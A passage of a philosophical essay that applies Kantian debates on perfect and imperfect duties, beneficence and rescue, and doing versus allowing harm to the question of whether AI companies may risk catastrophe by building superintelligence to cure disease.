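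The most notorious case comes from Kant's essay *On a Supposed Right to Lie from Philanthropy* (1797). Benjamin Constant had objected that if lying is always wrong, it must be wrong to lie to a murderer who asks whether his intended victim is hiding in your house. Kant agreed. He also argued that liars are responsible for whatever follows from their lies, even if they could not have foreseen it. Suppose you say that the victim is out, and he has slipped away without your noticing. The murderer leaves, meets him in the street and kills him. Kant thinks a court could rightly hold you responsible for the death.

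Many Kantians find this embarrassing. Christine Korsgaard tried to rescue the theory by confining the ban on lying to an ideal world without murderers. Salam replies that people need moral guidance most when they are dealing with evil, so a theory that works only in the absence of evil isn't much use.

A few of the questions Kant leaves open suggest more flexibility. He asks, for example, whether a man with rabies did wrong by killing himself so that he would not harm others in his madness (6:423). If perfect duties always prevailed, the answer should have been obvious to Kant. But these open questions are weak evidence against several explicit statements by Kant.

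### White and Salmieri on the stronger ground

In *Despite Complications and Inconsistencies, the Core of Kantian Ethics Is Classically Liberal* (Cato Unbound, 2016), the philosopher Mark White nevertheless cites the passage about grounds to argue that, in Kant's considered view, perfect duties do not automatically take precedence. He thinks Kant misapplied his own principles to the case of the murderer. In White's view, the ground for helping is stronger because an innocent life is at stake and the duty not to lie is owed to the person wrongfully threatening it.

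Gregory Salmieri objects, in Cato Unbound's *Kant vs. White on Conflicts of Duty*, that the passage describes no such weighing. He gives an example from his teens, when he had a rule of taking every chance to play blues guitar for an audience. One night a bar manager asked whether he was over 21, and he could not go on stage without lying. On Salmieri's reading of Kant, his rule was only his own way of fulfilling the duty to develop his talents, so it never obliged him to play that night. The ban on lying did oblige him, so he could develop his talents only in ways that his perfect duties allowed.

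Salmieri also denies that Kant thinks an innocent life can ground a duty. He says Kant grounds every duty in the fact that nobody can will the opposite maxim as a universal law, not in what happens to the victim.

This goes too far, because if all real grounds were the same, Kant would have had little reason to call some of them stronger. Timmermann (2013), in *Kantian Dilemmas?*, offers a more moderate reading, in which conflicts arise only among ethical duties and between grounds that are not conclusive. The ground that loses can still be a good reason, which explains why people sometimes regret what they had to leave undone. Timmermann admits it is hard to say in theory what makes one ground stronger than another. On this reading, Kant might weigh a neighbour's needs against a parent's, but not a friend's needs against a creditor's right to payment.

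Salmieri is closer to Kant on the main point, since the lectures and the handwritten note are hard to reconcile with White's interpretation. White may still be right about what to tell the murderer, but his argument supports the AI company less than it seems to, because it depends partly on who is owed the truth. The murderer caused the emergency and wants the truth so that he can kill someone, whereas the farmer in Peru threatens nobody and her own life is at stake.

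### Twelve distinctions

The third premise, or priority claim, might be true even if people find Kant's example repellent. Salam therefore asks whether the distinction between perfect and imperfect duties supports it. He identifies twelve ways Kant draws the distinction and judges nine of them untenable. The other three distinguish duties by whether they leave latitude, admit exceptions or prescribe an end. In Salam's view, none of the twelve supports the priority claim.

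Latitude seems the most promising reason to think that perfect duties always prevail. Suppose I can fulfil my duty to help others by visiting a sick neighbour on Monday, Tuesday or Wednesday, and I have promised to be somewhere else on Wednesday. I should keep the promise and visit on one of the other days. I then fulfil both duties, so the perfect duty hasn't overridden the imperfect one. Now suppose the promise rules out all three days and the neighbour will die without a visit. I can no longer fulfil both duties, and having a choice of days in the usual case doesn't show that the duty to help matters less.

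Timmermann has defended the priority of perfect duties by appealing to Kant's two tests. A maxim that cannot be conceived as a universal law cannot be willed as one either, so maxims that violate perfect duties fail both tests, while those that violate imperfect duties fail only one. Salam answers that failing either test is enough to rule a maxim out, so failing both cannot rule it out any further.

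The fact that perfect duties can be enforced doesn't show that they always prevail either. Salam imagines someone who can either repay a penny to a rich lender or give a million pounds to the poor, but not both. The law can compel only the repayment, yet it would be absurd to insist on repaying the penny.

Another argument ranks perfect duties above imperfect ones by comparing both with inclinations, but Salam points out that its second step is false. Kant says that I may never lie because I feel like it, but I may sometimes go to the cinema when I could have helped someone. The argument is that perfect duties therefore outrank inclinations, and inclinations outrank imperfect duties. But although I may skip one act of helping, no inclination ever outranks the duty to help, which I may not abandon.

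These arguments, except perhaps the one about the penny, don't prove that the priority claim is false. They show that its defenders must look at what particular duties protect, and that calling one duty "perfect" and another "imperfect" doesn't settle which prevails. This helps defenders of the strict position less than they might hope, but it doesn't help the builders much either, since the risk they want to impose on the farmer is nothing like failing to repay a penny.

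### When neither duty wins

Salam replaces the priority claim with a weaker one, which he calls the privilege claim. When a perfect duty conflicts with an imperfect one, sometimes the perfect duty takes precedence, and otherwise the agent is free to choose between them. He argues this because an imperfect duty can sometimes become as inflexible as a perfect one. If someone in front of me is dying, I can't excuse myself by promising to help somebody else next week. Salam thinks the grounds for the two duties are equal in weight in such a case.

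To find out whether a conflict is of this kind, he proposes asking three questions:

- Would the help preserve someone's life, or only make it better?
- Could a later act of helping take its place?
- Has the agent already helped as many people as the duty requires?

An agent may choose between a perfect duty and an imperfect duty to help only if the help would preserve life, nothing later could replace it, and the agent has not yet helped enough. Otherwise the perfect duty prevails. In the case of the murderer at the door, the first two conditions are met, and the third depends on how much the householder has helped in the past. Salam himself doubts the third condition because he rejects the idea that helping becomes optional beyond some number of acts.

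Applied to AI, the first question separates two benefits that the companies usually promise together, cures and material abundance. Cures preserve lives, and abundance would do the same for people who are now too poor to survive, but for most people it would only improve their lives. On Salam's view, then, making comfortable people richer could never justify breaching a perfect duty.

The second question is harder for the builders. In one of Salam's examples, I can save one person today by lying or a different person tomorrow without lying, but not both. He concludes that I must wait, although the person I could have saved today will die. By the same reasoning, if slower, safer research could save as many lives as superintelligence, the company must choose the slower research, even though it would save different people. The company could object that delay would save fewer people in total,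 in which case the later help would not be a full substitute.

The third question leads to the strange result that a company which had already paid for thousands of ordinary treatments would have less freedom to build superintelligence than one that had never helped anyone.

Even if the builders pass all three tests, Salam's view only permits them to breach the duty and never requires it, so they could not say that beneficence left them no choice.

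Salam's talk of equal weights is also hard to accept. If the duty to save one fugitive weighs exactly as much as the duty not to lie, the duty to save two should weigh more, and lying should then be compulsory. Salam doesn't allow this, because he thinks an imperfect duty can become as strong as a perfect one but never stronger.

The case of a surgeon who could save five patients by killing one is a worse problem. The operation would preserve lives, the patients cannot wait, and the surgeon may not yet have helped enough people, so Salam's three questions would permit it. Salam could reply that another part of Kant's ethics forbids it, such as the ban on treating people merely as means. But then that ban, rather than the three questions, would rule out the operation, and the company would have to deal separately with whatever part of Kant's ethics protects the farmer.

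### Cummiskey and the greater number

David Cummiskey thinks that Kant's premises lead to a much more radical conclusion. In *Consequentialism, Egoism, and the Moral Law* (2010), he argues that Kant's real opponent was a sophisticated egoist, who pursues their own pleasure rationally. Kant's arguments therefore give no good reason to reject consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one with the best results. A consequentialist can accept Kant's claim that a good will is not good because of what it achieves, since someone who tries to save a drowning child and fails may have as good a will as someone who succeeds.

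Cummiskey's positive argument starts from the idea that rational beings have unconditional value. He argues that morality's aim is therefore for them to exist and flourish, and that those who would have to die to save a greater number are not entitled to special treatment. On this view, the duty not to kill can give way when killing a few would save many.

*Can Kant tell us what to do?* replies that this gets Kant's reasoning backwards. For Kant, something is good because every rational being could accept it, so a sacrifice must be judged by whether everyone affected could agree to it, not by how many rational beings remain afterward. *Kant and Consequentialism (Reflections on Cummiskey’s Kantian Consequentialism)* (2018) adds that Kant thinks people should pay some attention to the results of their actions but never makes results the test of whether an act is moral.

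The replies seem right as an account of Kant. But they don't entirely rule out Cummiskey's conclusion, because people might agree to a rule that saves the greater number if none of them knew which group they would be in. It's unclear whether Kant would accept such an agreement, since the person on the operating table does know which group they are in.

If Cummiskey is right, the third premise is false, but that alone doesn't permit the company to build. It would still have to show that building would preserve more rational beings than waiting. The dispute would then be much the same as the one between Barnett and his critics, about how large the risk is and how much a delay would reduce it.

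### How demanding beneficence is

Someone might try to strengthen the builders' case by interpreting the duty of beneficence more strictly. Wilson (2017) describes two camps among Kant's interpreters. Thomas Hill and others think we may sometimes pass up a chance to help merely because we would rather do something else. Timmermann, Barbara Herman and others deny this, and hold that the duty is wide only because it doesn't specify particular acts for every situation.

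Kleingeld shares the stricter view. In one of her examples, a student may put off helping people while she studies for an exam, because developing her talents is also a duty. But she must stop studying to help an injured hiker. Timmermann says that a donor may choose between Oxfam and the German charity Brot für die Welt, but may not keep the money just because that would be nicer. Both rely heavily on Kant's remark that a wide duty permits us only to limit one maxim of duty by another (6:390).

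In *Kant on Imperfect Duties*, Galvin (2025) defends the looser reading. He takes Kant's remark as an example of how someone can hold back on one duty without abandoning it, not as a complete list of excuses. Kant also defines a perfect duty as one that allows no exception in the interest of inclination (4:421), which would be an odd way to pick out perfect duties if imperfect ones allowed none either.

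Galvin then tests a more modest maxim of helping others, but not every time, and not when it would be too burdensome. If everyone acted on it, I might need help and not get it. But I would have willed only that help be uncertain, not that nobody help me, and that involves no contradiction. He also objects that on the strict reading the duty would apply at every waking moment, since people in rich countries can nearly always help somebody. His own reading has limits, however. He doubts that Elon Musk would even count as acting beneficently if he gave Oxfam five dollars.

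Galvin's maxim seems to pass Kant's test, though Kant's sentence about limiting one duty by another is more naturally read as a restriction than as an example. The dispute affects what a company should do after it stops building superintelligence. On the stricter reading, it must keep helping the sick in other ways unless another duty prevents it, while on Galvin's it may sometimes do something else.

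The company may not use forbidden means on either reading, just as a person who must give away everything they can spare still may not give away their neighbour's car. Timmermann says that we must pursue the ends of imperfect duties when the occasion arises and "it is otherwise permissible to do so", and he includes the laws of strict duty among the limits. Kleingeld says that we may not lie to some people to benefit others. Galvin disagrees with them about a great deal but concedes that "perfect beats imperfect".

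### Required ends and forbidden means

The case of the neighbour's car suggests a way to defend the strict position without the priority claim. People often confuse the idea that perfect duties outweigh imperfect ones with the idea that a duty to pursue an end does not authorise every means to it. Only the first requires us to compare the two duties and find the perfect one heavier. A hospital fundraiser's job is to raise money for patients, but we can know that the job never included permission to forge donors' signatures without comparing the patients' needs with the donors' losses.

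Beneficence can work in the same way. In *Kantian duties to the self explained and defended*, Timmermann explains how ordinary acts can become obligatory when a moral end requires them. Someone who ought to help the poor may have to fill in a cheque to Oxfam, although there is no general duty to fill in cheques. But he is describing morally neutral acts, so it doesn't follow that serving a good end makes a wrong act obligatory, or even permissible.

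In Kantian ethics, beneficence operates only within the space that perfect duties leave. The reverse is conceivable, since a morality could ban lying only when nobody needed help. A Kantian can defend the first ordering by comparing what the two duties require. If I refuse to lie to the murderer, I can still have his victim's safety as my end, and act on it by barring the door or stalling him. Lying could serve the same end, but it would break the duty never to lie, so only refusing is compatible with both duties.

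Salam rejects a similar argument because, when no other act would work as well, keeping the perfect duty still makes the end harder to achieve. That is true, and the victim may die as a result. But *Can Kant tell us what to do?* points out that, for Kant, fulfilling an imperfect duty doesn't depend on achieving the end, because success is often outside our control. The duty requires us to really strive for the end, and a person who wouldn't even bolt the door could hardly claim to have done so.

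The case of the doctor who misses lunch is a weaker objection to the strict position than it first appears. Few friends would hold him to his promise in those circumstances, and most would say he never promised to come whatever happened. The case of the debtor with the penny is harder to answer, since the lender may insist on payment. The sensible response is to admit that a great enough good can excuse a trivial breach. A defender of the strict position could accept this and claim only that no benefit excuses gambling with someone's life, but would then need an argument for treating the gamble differently from the penny. Without one, the position becomes threshold deontology with a high threshold.

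The point about means is enough to rule out some of the company's possible wrongs. A company that lies to regulators can't defend the lie by appealing to its duty to help the sick, just as the fundraiser can't defend the forgery that way.

The case is less clear when the only means to an end is dangerous. Kant holds that whoever wills an end also wills the necessary means to it, insofar as they are rational (4:417). If superintelligence were the only possible way to cure a disease, someone who had made that cure their end would have to build superintelligence or give up the end. Kant would let them give it up, because the duty of beneficence requires them to promote other people's happiness, not to cure this disease in particular. That is consistent, but someone with the disease may have a stronger claim to help if hers is the sort of emergency in which helping is no longer optional.

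It is also difficult to decide whether the dangerous means is wrong at all. Forging a signature is wrong whether the money goes to a hospital or a casino. But Tenenbaum's sample rules allow a person to endanger someone's life to secure a very significant good, so we can't tell whether the company is breaking them until we know what it hopes to achieve. The cures therefore help determine whether the company has breached a perfect duty, before any conflict between duties arises.

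A Kantian could try to appeal to the farmer's right to freedom to argue that the cures shouldn't count as a reason for taking the risk. But if that right allows driving partly because everyone benefits from it, the company can ask why everyone's benefit from medicine shouldn't count in the same way.

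## When does helping become strictly required?

Someone whose disease might be curable only by superintelligence could object that helping her is more than an imperfect duty. If you pass a child drowning in a shallow pond and can pull her out with no harm beyond wet clothes, you must do so, even if you gave generously to charity last week. If cancer patients are in the child's position, AI companies may also be strictly required to help them.

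The drowning child is a problem for Kant because walking past her doesn't obviously break a perfect duty. *A Funeral March for Those Drowning in Shallow Ponds* (Sticker, 2019) makes the problem harder by imagining passers-by who aren't selfish. One plays the child a funeral march on her violin, to practise. Another hurries past to help a friend move a piano. Neither enjoys it, and Kant counts developing one's talents and helping others as imperfect duties. If people may choose how to fulfil such duties, it is hard to say what these two have done wrong.

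### Why nobody may walk past the pond

Barbara Herman's solution is to separate two duties of helping. As Stohr (2011) explains in *Kantian Beneficence and the Problem of Obligatory Aid*, Herman starts from what Kant calls true needs, which she takes to be whatever people must have to keep setting and pursuing ends at all. Everyone depends on others to meet these needs, so nobody can rationally will that people ignore them. Herman concludes that we have a strict duty of mutual aid to meet other people's true needs whenever we can do so without sacrificing our own. Other help is kindness, which leaves us a choice. Changing a stranger's tyre is usually a kindness, but it becomes a strict duty if he is in great distress on his way to hospital, even if you helped somebody else yesterday.

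This would suit the builders, since survival is clearly a true need. But Stohr thinks Herman's duty demands too much in some cases and too little in others. Suppose a wealthy surgeon volunteers for two weeks in a poor country. More patients will die if she leaves, and her own true needs are not at stake, so Herman's duty seems never to let her go home. But it demands too little of a man standing by the buttons in a lift, who ought to hold the door for a group of elderly people even though they could easily take the next one. Sticker adds that Kant meant true needs to depend on what matters to each individual, which makes them a poor basis for a strict duty that is the same for everyone.

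Stohr argues that beneficence includes a narrow duty never to be indifferent to others as people with ends of their own. There are usually many ways to avoid indifference. If you want to see a concert, I can buy you a ticket, lend you an umbrella for the queue or just wish you luck. But sometimes the only way is to help, and then I must. A driver who has already stopped for three crashed cars on the way home must still stop for the fourth, because she could not sincerely apologise to a dying man for choosing to get home to dinner instead. The surgeon may fly home, but if one last patient is in the waiting room, she should operate on him first if she possibly can.

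Hope objects that a ban on indifference cannot be a perfect duty, because a person must be able to keep a perfect duty towards everyone at once, and nobody can avoid being indifferent to most of humanity. Stohr could reply that by indifference she means the attitude that someone's ends don't count, which we can avoid even towards people we will never meet. But this reply makes the duty easier to keep towards billions of strangers by reducing what it requires us to do for each of them.

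Hope prefers to say that an imperfect duty can produce a particular obligation that nobody may neglect. If you collapse in front of me and I don't bother to call an ambulance, I can't claim to have made helping others one of my ends. Alice Pinheiro Walla makes the same point in *Kant's Moral Theory and Demandingness*, writing that in some circumstances "latitude shrinks away".

Violetta Igneski goes further in her dissertation, *Rescue and the Duty to Aid* (2001), arguing that rescuing the child is a perfect duty, while helping needy people in distant places is an imperfect one. The rescuer has fulfilled the duty after doing one particular thing, whereas someone who helps the needy can do a fair share but never finishes. Igneski doesn't claim that either duty is always more pressing.

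Sticker's explanation is the most convincing of these, because it needs nothing beyond Kant's own argument for beneficence. A self-reliant person could will a world in which nobody helps with small things, but he cannot will that everyone abandon him in *Noth* (distress), a need so serious that it threatens nearly all his ends. Distress is therefore much of the reason there is a duty to help at all, and people who ignore it when they decide whom to help haven't understood the duty. The violinist can practise tomorrow, but the child needs saving now. She also can't excuse herself by pointing to the people she has saved before, since she wouldn't accept that excuse if she were drowning.

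None of this gives the child a right to be rescued. Sticker and Hope both deny that she has one, and Hope argues for this with an example. Three men are stranded on separate rocks in a rising tide, and I have time to save only two. If I save two, I have done everything morality requires, so I haven't wronged the third man. He therefore had no right to my help, and neither did the other two, since they were in the same position.

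The argument is less decisive than it looks, because being unable to satisfy everyone doesn't show that nobody has a claim. A bankrupt who can pay only two of his three creditors still owes the third. Hope could answer that the unpaid creditor is wronged, unlike the drowned man. That seems true, but it might be because the men had only a right to a fair effort at rescue, which I made. A state can also create a right that Kant's ethics doesn't supply. Sticker mentions that German law punishes bystanders who refuse to help people in peril.

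### A patient waiting for AI

Suppose a woman has pancreatic cancer that no existing drug can stop, and a company believes that superintelligence could find a cure. Under Stohr's account, whether refusing to help her would be indifference depends partly on how urgent her need is, how close the helper is, how much the helper would have to sacrifice, and whether anyone else is likely to help. The pond case is easy because a particular child is in grave danger, the passer-by can save her with little sacrifice, and no one else is there.

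The patient's need is as grave as the child's. She is also a particular person, although the people AI eventually saves may not include her. A duty to rescue can hold even when we don't know whom we would save. A lifeboat crew that receives a distress signal, for example, must launch without knowing who is on board. However, Stohr thinks that refusing people who ask us directly can humiliate them, which is an additional reason to help them. That reason applies to a patient who begs a company for an untested drug, but not to someone who will fall ill in 2040.

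The biggest difference is that the passer-by can wade in and lift the child out, whereas the company has no cure to give the patient, only a research programme that might succeed after she is dead. Even an optimist like Amodei expects most cures to be years away. Building superintelligence for her sake is therefore more like learning to swim in case a child falls into a pond one day.

People have some duty to prepare for emergencies. The philosopher Philippa Foot thought it contrary to charity not to learn elementary first aid, and Stohr thinks Kantians should agree. But Stohr also assumes that a person may become a philosopher rather than a surgeon, even though a surgeon could save more lives. This duty lets people choose how to prepare, especially when one way is far more dangerous than the others.

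The burden of helping is also very different, because the company may even make money while other people bear the danger. If you could save the drowning child only by opening a sluice gate, with a 3% chance of flooding the village downstream, you might agonise over it, but nobody would think you were strictly required to open the gate. Sticker points out that Kant had reservations about a man who died trying to save people from a shipwreck, because the man might have breached a duty to himself. If danger to the rescuer can make a rescue optional, danger to people who never volunteered should do so at least as easily.

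The company could reply that the villagers are in danger of drowning too, and that opening the gate would make them all safer in the long run. If true, this might help show that the company is permitted to open the gate, but it would not show that the company is required to, particularly if the villagers would rather look for another way to save the child.

The company is also not the only possible rescuer. Universities, drug companies and governments all look for cancer treatments, and several AI companies are trying to build superintelligence. If a rival would build it anyway, as builders often say, the patient doesn't depend on this company as the child depends on a lone passer-by. A company that says it must build superintelligence to save patients, and also that stopping is pointless because rivals would continue, has to explain why those rivals couldn't find the cure.

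The literature on rescue gives much better support to a duty to help a different patient, one who will die because she can't afford an existing drug. A rich company could pay for it today without endangering anyone. If AI companies have a strict duty to rescue people from disease, paying for such drugs is the most obvious place to start.

### One long emergency or a standing need

Supporters of faster development might say that this puts too much weight on the individual patient. In their view, so many people die every day that all of humanity is in an emergency, which has lasted so long that people no longer notice it.

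Sticker distinguishes distress, which is any serious need, from an emergency, in which the need is also immediate. A patient with weeks to live is in an emergency, but a healthy 40-year-old is not, even though ageing will eventually kill him. The passer-by at the pond has no choice about helping partly because there is no time to look for another way to save the child. Someone who wants to end ageing could say that the 40-year-old is drowning slowly, but if everyone were in a pool that took 40 years to fill, they would have time to reject a dangerous way of draining it and look for a safer one.

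This offers little comfort to people whose lives are already in danger. At any moment some people are dying, so humanity's permanent need is made up of individual emergencies. The same is true of hunger, and Kantians have long worried about what would follow if every such case obliged us as strictly as the child in the pond does. Sticker reports that Herman feared we would come to treat a person as a "warehouse" of skills and possessions for others to draw on. Sticker thinks that a duty to develop one's own abilities can limit the demand for repeated rescues, but he leaves open whether the argument about the pond extends to sick people far away.

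Stohr's example of the surgeon suggests an answer. When thousands of people need operations, they can reasonably expect someone to help, and the surgeon has to do her part, but they can't reasonably expect her to stay forever. Societies handle ongoing needs by dividing the work: they run hospitals, fund research and employ people to be on call. This leaves individuals and companies latitude, although a society that did nothing would have no excuse.

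The companies themselves don't treat disease as an emergency that overrides everything else. If it were one, they would have to put their computing power into medical research before using it to write software or answer customers' emails. They could fairly say that this other work pays for the research, but that defence assumes they have latitude in how they help.

Latitude is easy to abuse. Stohr (2023), in *Kant, Vice, and Global Poverty*, describes comfortable people who give modest sums to Oxfam, buy fair-trade goods and think of themselves as generous, while living much like people who don't care at all. She treats indifference as a matter of degree and, following Kant, says that our wish to think well of ourselves hides it from us. An AI executive who enjoys wealth and fame and describes the work as saving lives should therefore be suspicious of their own self-image, as should a critic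 who wants AI stopped for the sake of humanity but has never supported any other way of curing disease.

### Who owes the help

An article in The Philosophers' Magazine distinguishes duties we choose, duties of justice and duties of philanthropy. People who join the US Marines promise to try to rescue fellow Marines, even at great risk to their own lives. A passer-by who sees a child drowning in a pond has made no such promise and doesn't have to risk her life. An AI company that predicts a cure hasn't promised one either. If it signs a contract to supply a drug, the buyer has a right to the drug, but a chief executive's hopeful essay doesn't give patients in general a right to a cure.

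The companies also plan to sell the benefits. For Kant, beneficence means helping others without hoping for anything in return (6:453), so selling a cure at a profit doesn't count. Selling medicine isn't wrong, and the patient recovers just the same, but a company that invokes the duty to help the sick should be judged by what it would give to patients who cannot pay.

In *The Metaphysics of Morals*, Kant says that most people who can afford to be generous can do so because unjust governments favour some citizens, which leaves others in need of help. He then asks whether a rich man's gift in these circumstances deserves to be called beneficence at all (6:454). He was blunter in his lectures on ethics. In a passage quoted in Cato Unbound's *Kant versus Classical Liberal Justice* (2016), he describes the giver as returning what a generally unjust system took, and treats charity as a debt that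 we owe because of other people's rights.

If that is right, some of what looks like an imperfect duty is a duty of repayment, which is much stricter. The essay in Cato Unbound objects that Kant assumes one person's wealth must come at another's expense. This is a good objection to the lectures, where Kant reasons that there would be no rich or poor if nobody took a larger share than his neighbour. A company that invents a drug hasn't taken it from anyone. The objection works less well against the later passage, where Kant blames unjust government rather than wealth itself.

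But even if a company owed the poor a large debt, that wouldn't give it a reason to build superintelligence, because it could repay them with money or existing medicines. A debtor may not risk his creditor's life in the hope of repaying her more generously, and the farmer in Peru would be one of the creditors.

Kant blames governments for the inequality, so it makes sense to look to them first for help. He allows the state to tax the wealthy to support people who cannot meet their most necessary needs (6:326). In later work, Herman also gives institutions the main responsibility for meeting essential needs. When institutions fail, other people inherit "secondary" obligations, which have to fit around their existing duties to themselves and their own communities.

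Wilson (2017), in *Balancing commitments*, asks why inherited obligations should come last. Suppose you promised to support someone and then failed to, so the task falls to me. Her need is as great as before, and I can't assume that all my other commitments outrank it. Wilson's point seems right, and it means a very rich company might inherit a heavy duty to people whose governments neglect them. But the company would inherit only the government's task of providing care, and no government had a duty to provide that care by endangering everyone else.

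Humanity can fund a laboratory or approve a drug only through states and other institutions. This is a difficulty for another possible view, that humanity as a whole owes the cures because everyone gets ill and everyone could contribute. If everyone does share the duty, it also seems odd for a few companies to choose the most dangerous way of fulfilling it without asking the others.

Kant holds that people decide for themselves what makes them happy, and this limits how anyone may help them, whoever owes the help. I may not force a gift on others because it fits my own idea of happiness, and Kant makes exceptions only for young children and the insane (6:454). The cancer patient probably wants the cure and may be willing to accept a large risk for it. The farmer may want the cure too, but not at that risk. A company that serves the patient's idea of happiness can therefore still be imposing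 its own idea on the farmer.

In the same passage, Kant imagines a landowner who takes away a serf's freedom to seek happiness in his own way, then looks after him like a father. Kant asks whether the landowner can call himself a benefactor, and suggests that taking away someone's freedom is so unjust that no amount of care would make it beneficence. An AI company doesn't own the farmer and might never interfere with her life. But if endangering her violates her right to freedom, the company can't call the danger part of a kindness to her.

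### The right to share in scientific progress

A patient might avoid all these difficulties about beneficence by claiming the benefits of AI as a human right. Article 15 of the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, a 1966 UN treaty, recognises everyone's right "to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress and its applications". If that right covers what AI could discover, then delivering cures is owed to patients and not just generous.

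Like the treaty on the right to life, the Covenant binds states, not companies. The United States, where several leading AI companies are based, signed it but never ratified it. States that have ratified it must take steps to conserve, develop and spread science, and must respect the freedom that research needs. Article 2 allows them to work gradually towards fully realising the rights, but they must use as much of their available resources as they can.

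The UN committee that monitors the Covenant explained the right in its General Comment 25 (2020). It counts both scientific knowledge and the material results of research, such as vaccines, as benefits. It wants states to ensure that people have access, without discrimination, to the applications of science they need for their health, and to prioritize public funding for research where the need is greatest. Such comments are influential interpretations but are not binding in the way the treaty is.

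The right therefore extends beyond existing discoveries. A state that could afford medical research but supported none would be failing to develop science, and people with incurable diseases could fairly complain. But the duty to support the search for cures does not require a state to find a particular cure by a particular date, which no state could guarantee, or to pursue superintelligence as the method. States still have considerable latitude over which research to fund, although here the people who lose out have a recognised right.

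The committee also considered dangerous research, and it endorses precaution when an action may cause unacceptable harm and the science is uncertain. Its examples of such harm include threats to human life and serious, effectively irreversible damage. A catastrophe caused by AI would involve both. The committee adds that precaution should not hold back beneficial science, and that in controversial cases the public should know the risks and take part in the decision. AI's builders can cite the point about beneficial science, but they have not met the condition about public participation.

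The patient's claim becomes much stronger once someone has found the cure. If a company discovered a drug for pancreatic cancer and her government could provide it but let her die because she was poor, she could accuse the government of denying her an existing benefit of science. She can't make that accusation if nobody has discovered the drug, but she can still demand that her government take the search seriously, and object if it abandons a promising line of research without a good reason.

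## Does halting AI wrong the people it would have helped?

A patient may have no right to a cure nobody has found, but she might still complain if someone forcibly stops a company from looking for it. In 2026, readers argued about this in the comments under Bostrom's paper comparing superintelligence to heart surgery. Barnett wrote that pausing AI would probably cause "grave harm to billions of currently living people" by delaying medical progress. Another commenter replied that delayed progress is only a forgone benefit.

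Barnett answered that if he got cancer and someone blocked the cure until it was too late, he would be dead whatever they called it. The reply was that nobody sues a scientist for retiring a year before she would have found the cure, or an agency for rejecting her grant, though people do sue a factory whose fumes gave them cancer. Barnett then compared AI regulation to holding a gun to a surgeon's head. The gunman clearly harms the patient, and Barnett thinks a government does the same if it forcibly stops AI companies from speeding up medicine, whereas a scientist who chooses other work doesn't block anyone.

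His opponent agreed about the gunman but denied that force makes the difference. A surgeon who walks out halfway through an operation also harms the patient, even though nobody forced him to leave. Someone who forces a scientist to retire harms the scientist, but not everyone her later discoveries would have helped. The opponent eventually conceded that people who die are harmed, but blamed the disease, and added that nobody has a right to the results of a scientist's work unless public money has already paid for it.

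The argument is partly about who has to justify themselves, because supporters of a halt need a much better reason for it if it harms people than if it only fails to help them.

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made a stronger accusation in an October 2023 manifesto. As TechRadar quotes him, "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and preventing AI that would have saved people is "a form of murder". He lists car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire among the causes of death that AI could prevent. A reply in Fortune (2023) asked whether anyone was seriously calling for slower AI in medicine, and what Andreessen had to say about the lives AI might end.

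"Murder" is the wrong word even if Andreessen is right that slowing AI would lead to deaths. People who campaign for a pause are trying to keep everyone alive, and would be glad if no patient died because of it. If they are mistaken about the risk, they resemble a health official who withdraws a safe vaccine out of misplaced caution. The official hasn't murdered anyone, even if his mistake kills thousands, though we could fairly call the mistake negligent if he never looked at the evidence.

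### Taking away the net

Barnett's surgeon raises a problem about people who prevent a rescue, which philosophers have discussed for decades. Philippa Foot distinguished doing harm from allowing it by how a person is related to the sequence of events that leads to the harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* explains that, in her view, a person does harm by starting the sequence or by keeping it going when it would otherwise have stopped. She counted failing to stop the sequence, or removing an obstacle that would have stopped it, as only allowing harm.

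On Foot's account, a government that bans AI merely allows cancer patients to die, because it doesn't cause their disease and at most removes an obstacle to it. But this reasoning is too lenient, because it implies that the gunman, who didn't cause the patient's illness either, also merely allows the patient to die.

Jeff McMahan showed the problem with a pair of cases, which Fiona Woollard discusses in *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I*. Someone jumps from a burning building towards a net a firefighter has put there. In one case, the jumper's enemy takes the net away. In the other, the firefighter moves it to catch two people jumping from another building. McMahan thinks the enemy does harm but the firefighter only allows it, because the firefighter is withdrawing help he was still giving. On McMahan's account, removing a barrier counts as allowing harm only if you provided the barrier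 yourself and it either isn't working yet or needs your continued help to work.

Woollard answers the objection that we judge the enemy harshly because he is malicious. She imagines a private citizen who needs a net to save his wife, Violet, from another burning building. If he takes his own net, he allows the jumper to die, which she thinks is permissible. If he takes the jumper's net, he does harm, and it is wrong. His motive is the same in both cases, so the difference must come from who owns the net.

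Matthew Hanser and Timothy Hall think preventing a rescue is a third category, distinct from ordinary killing and ordinary letting die. Everyday cases make this view appealing. The essay *Shouldn’t it matter to the victim?* describes someone who cancels an automatic donation that would have saved a life. If cancelling counts as killing, it is safer never to set up such a donation, and people should think hard before criticising a grant application that would otherwise succeed.

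An AI company that stops its own research is like the citizen who takes back his own net, but a government that stops the company is different because it wasn't providing the help. Frances Kamm argues that letting someone die can be easier to justify than killing because the victim loses only life they would have had through your help. A patient who dies because of a ban loses life she would have had through the company's help, not the government's. So Barnett is right that banning a line of research is closer to doing harm than giving it up is.

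His comparison still makes the two cases seem more alike than they are. The surgeon has already begun to operate, while the AI company has no treatment to give yet, and the patient doesn't own the company's computers.

Barnett's surgeon also endangers nobody. In her 1967 essay on abortion, Foot imagined a hospital that could save five patients by making a gas, but doing so would release lethal fumes into the room of a sixth patient who can't be moved. She thought the hospital must not make the gas. If a doctor tried to make it anyway and the hospital's director locked him out of the laboratory, the director would be forcibly preventing a rescue, and the five would die. But he wouldn't have wronged them, because they had no right to a rescue that would kill someone else.

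If the fumes had a one-in-a-billion chance of reaching the sixth patient, the director would be wrong to lock the door. AI falls somewhere between these cases, and people disagree about where. The company can add that the sixth patient also needs the gas. That is a good reason to ask him whether he will accept the danger, but not to decide for him. Much of the dispute about the word "harm" is therefore about how large the risk is and who may accept it.

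### Regulators who block medicines

Governments already stop willing companies from selling drugs to willing patients. In *Pharmaceutical Freedom* (2017), the philosopher Jessica Flanigan argues that this often violates the patients' rights. She starts from informed consent. A doctor may not treat a competent patient who refuses, even if the patient will die without treatment, because it is her body and she is usually the best judge of which risks are worth taking. Flanigan thinks the same reasons give the patient a right to take a dangerous drug. An official who keeps it from her is interfering with her, not just declining to help. Flanigan would still let agencies test drugs, certify them and publish warnings, but patients could ignore the advice.

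American courts have been less sympathetic to a similar claim. The Abigail Alliance, a patients' group, argued that terminally ill people have a constitutional right to buy drugs that have passed only the first safety trials. A federal appeals court rejected the argument in 2007.

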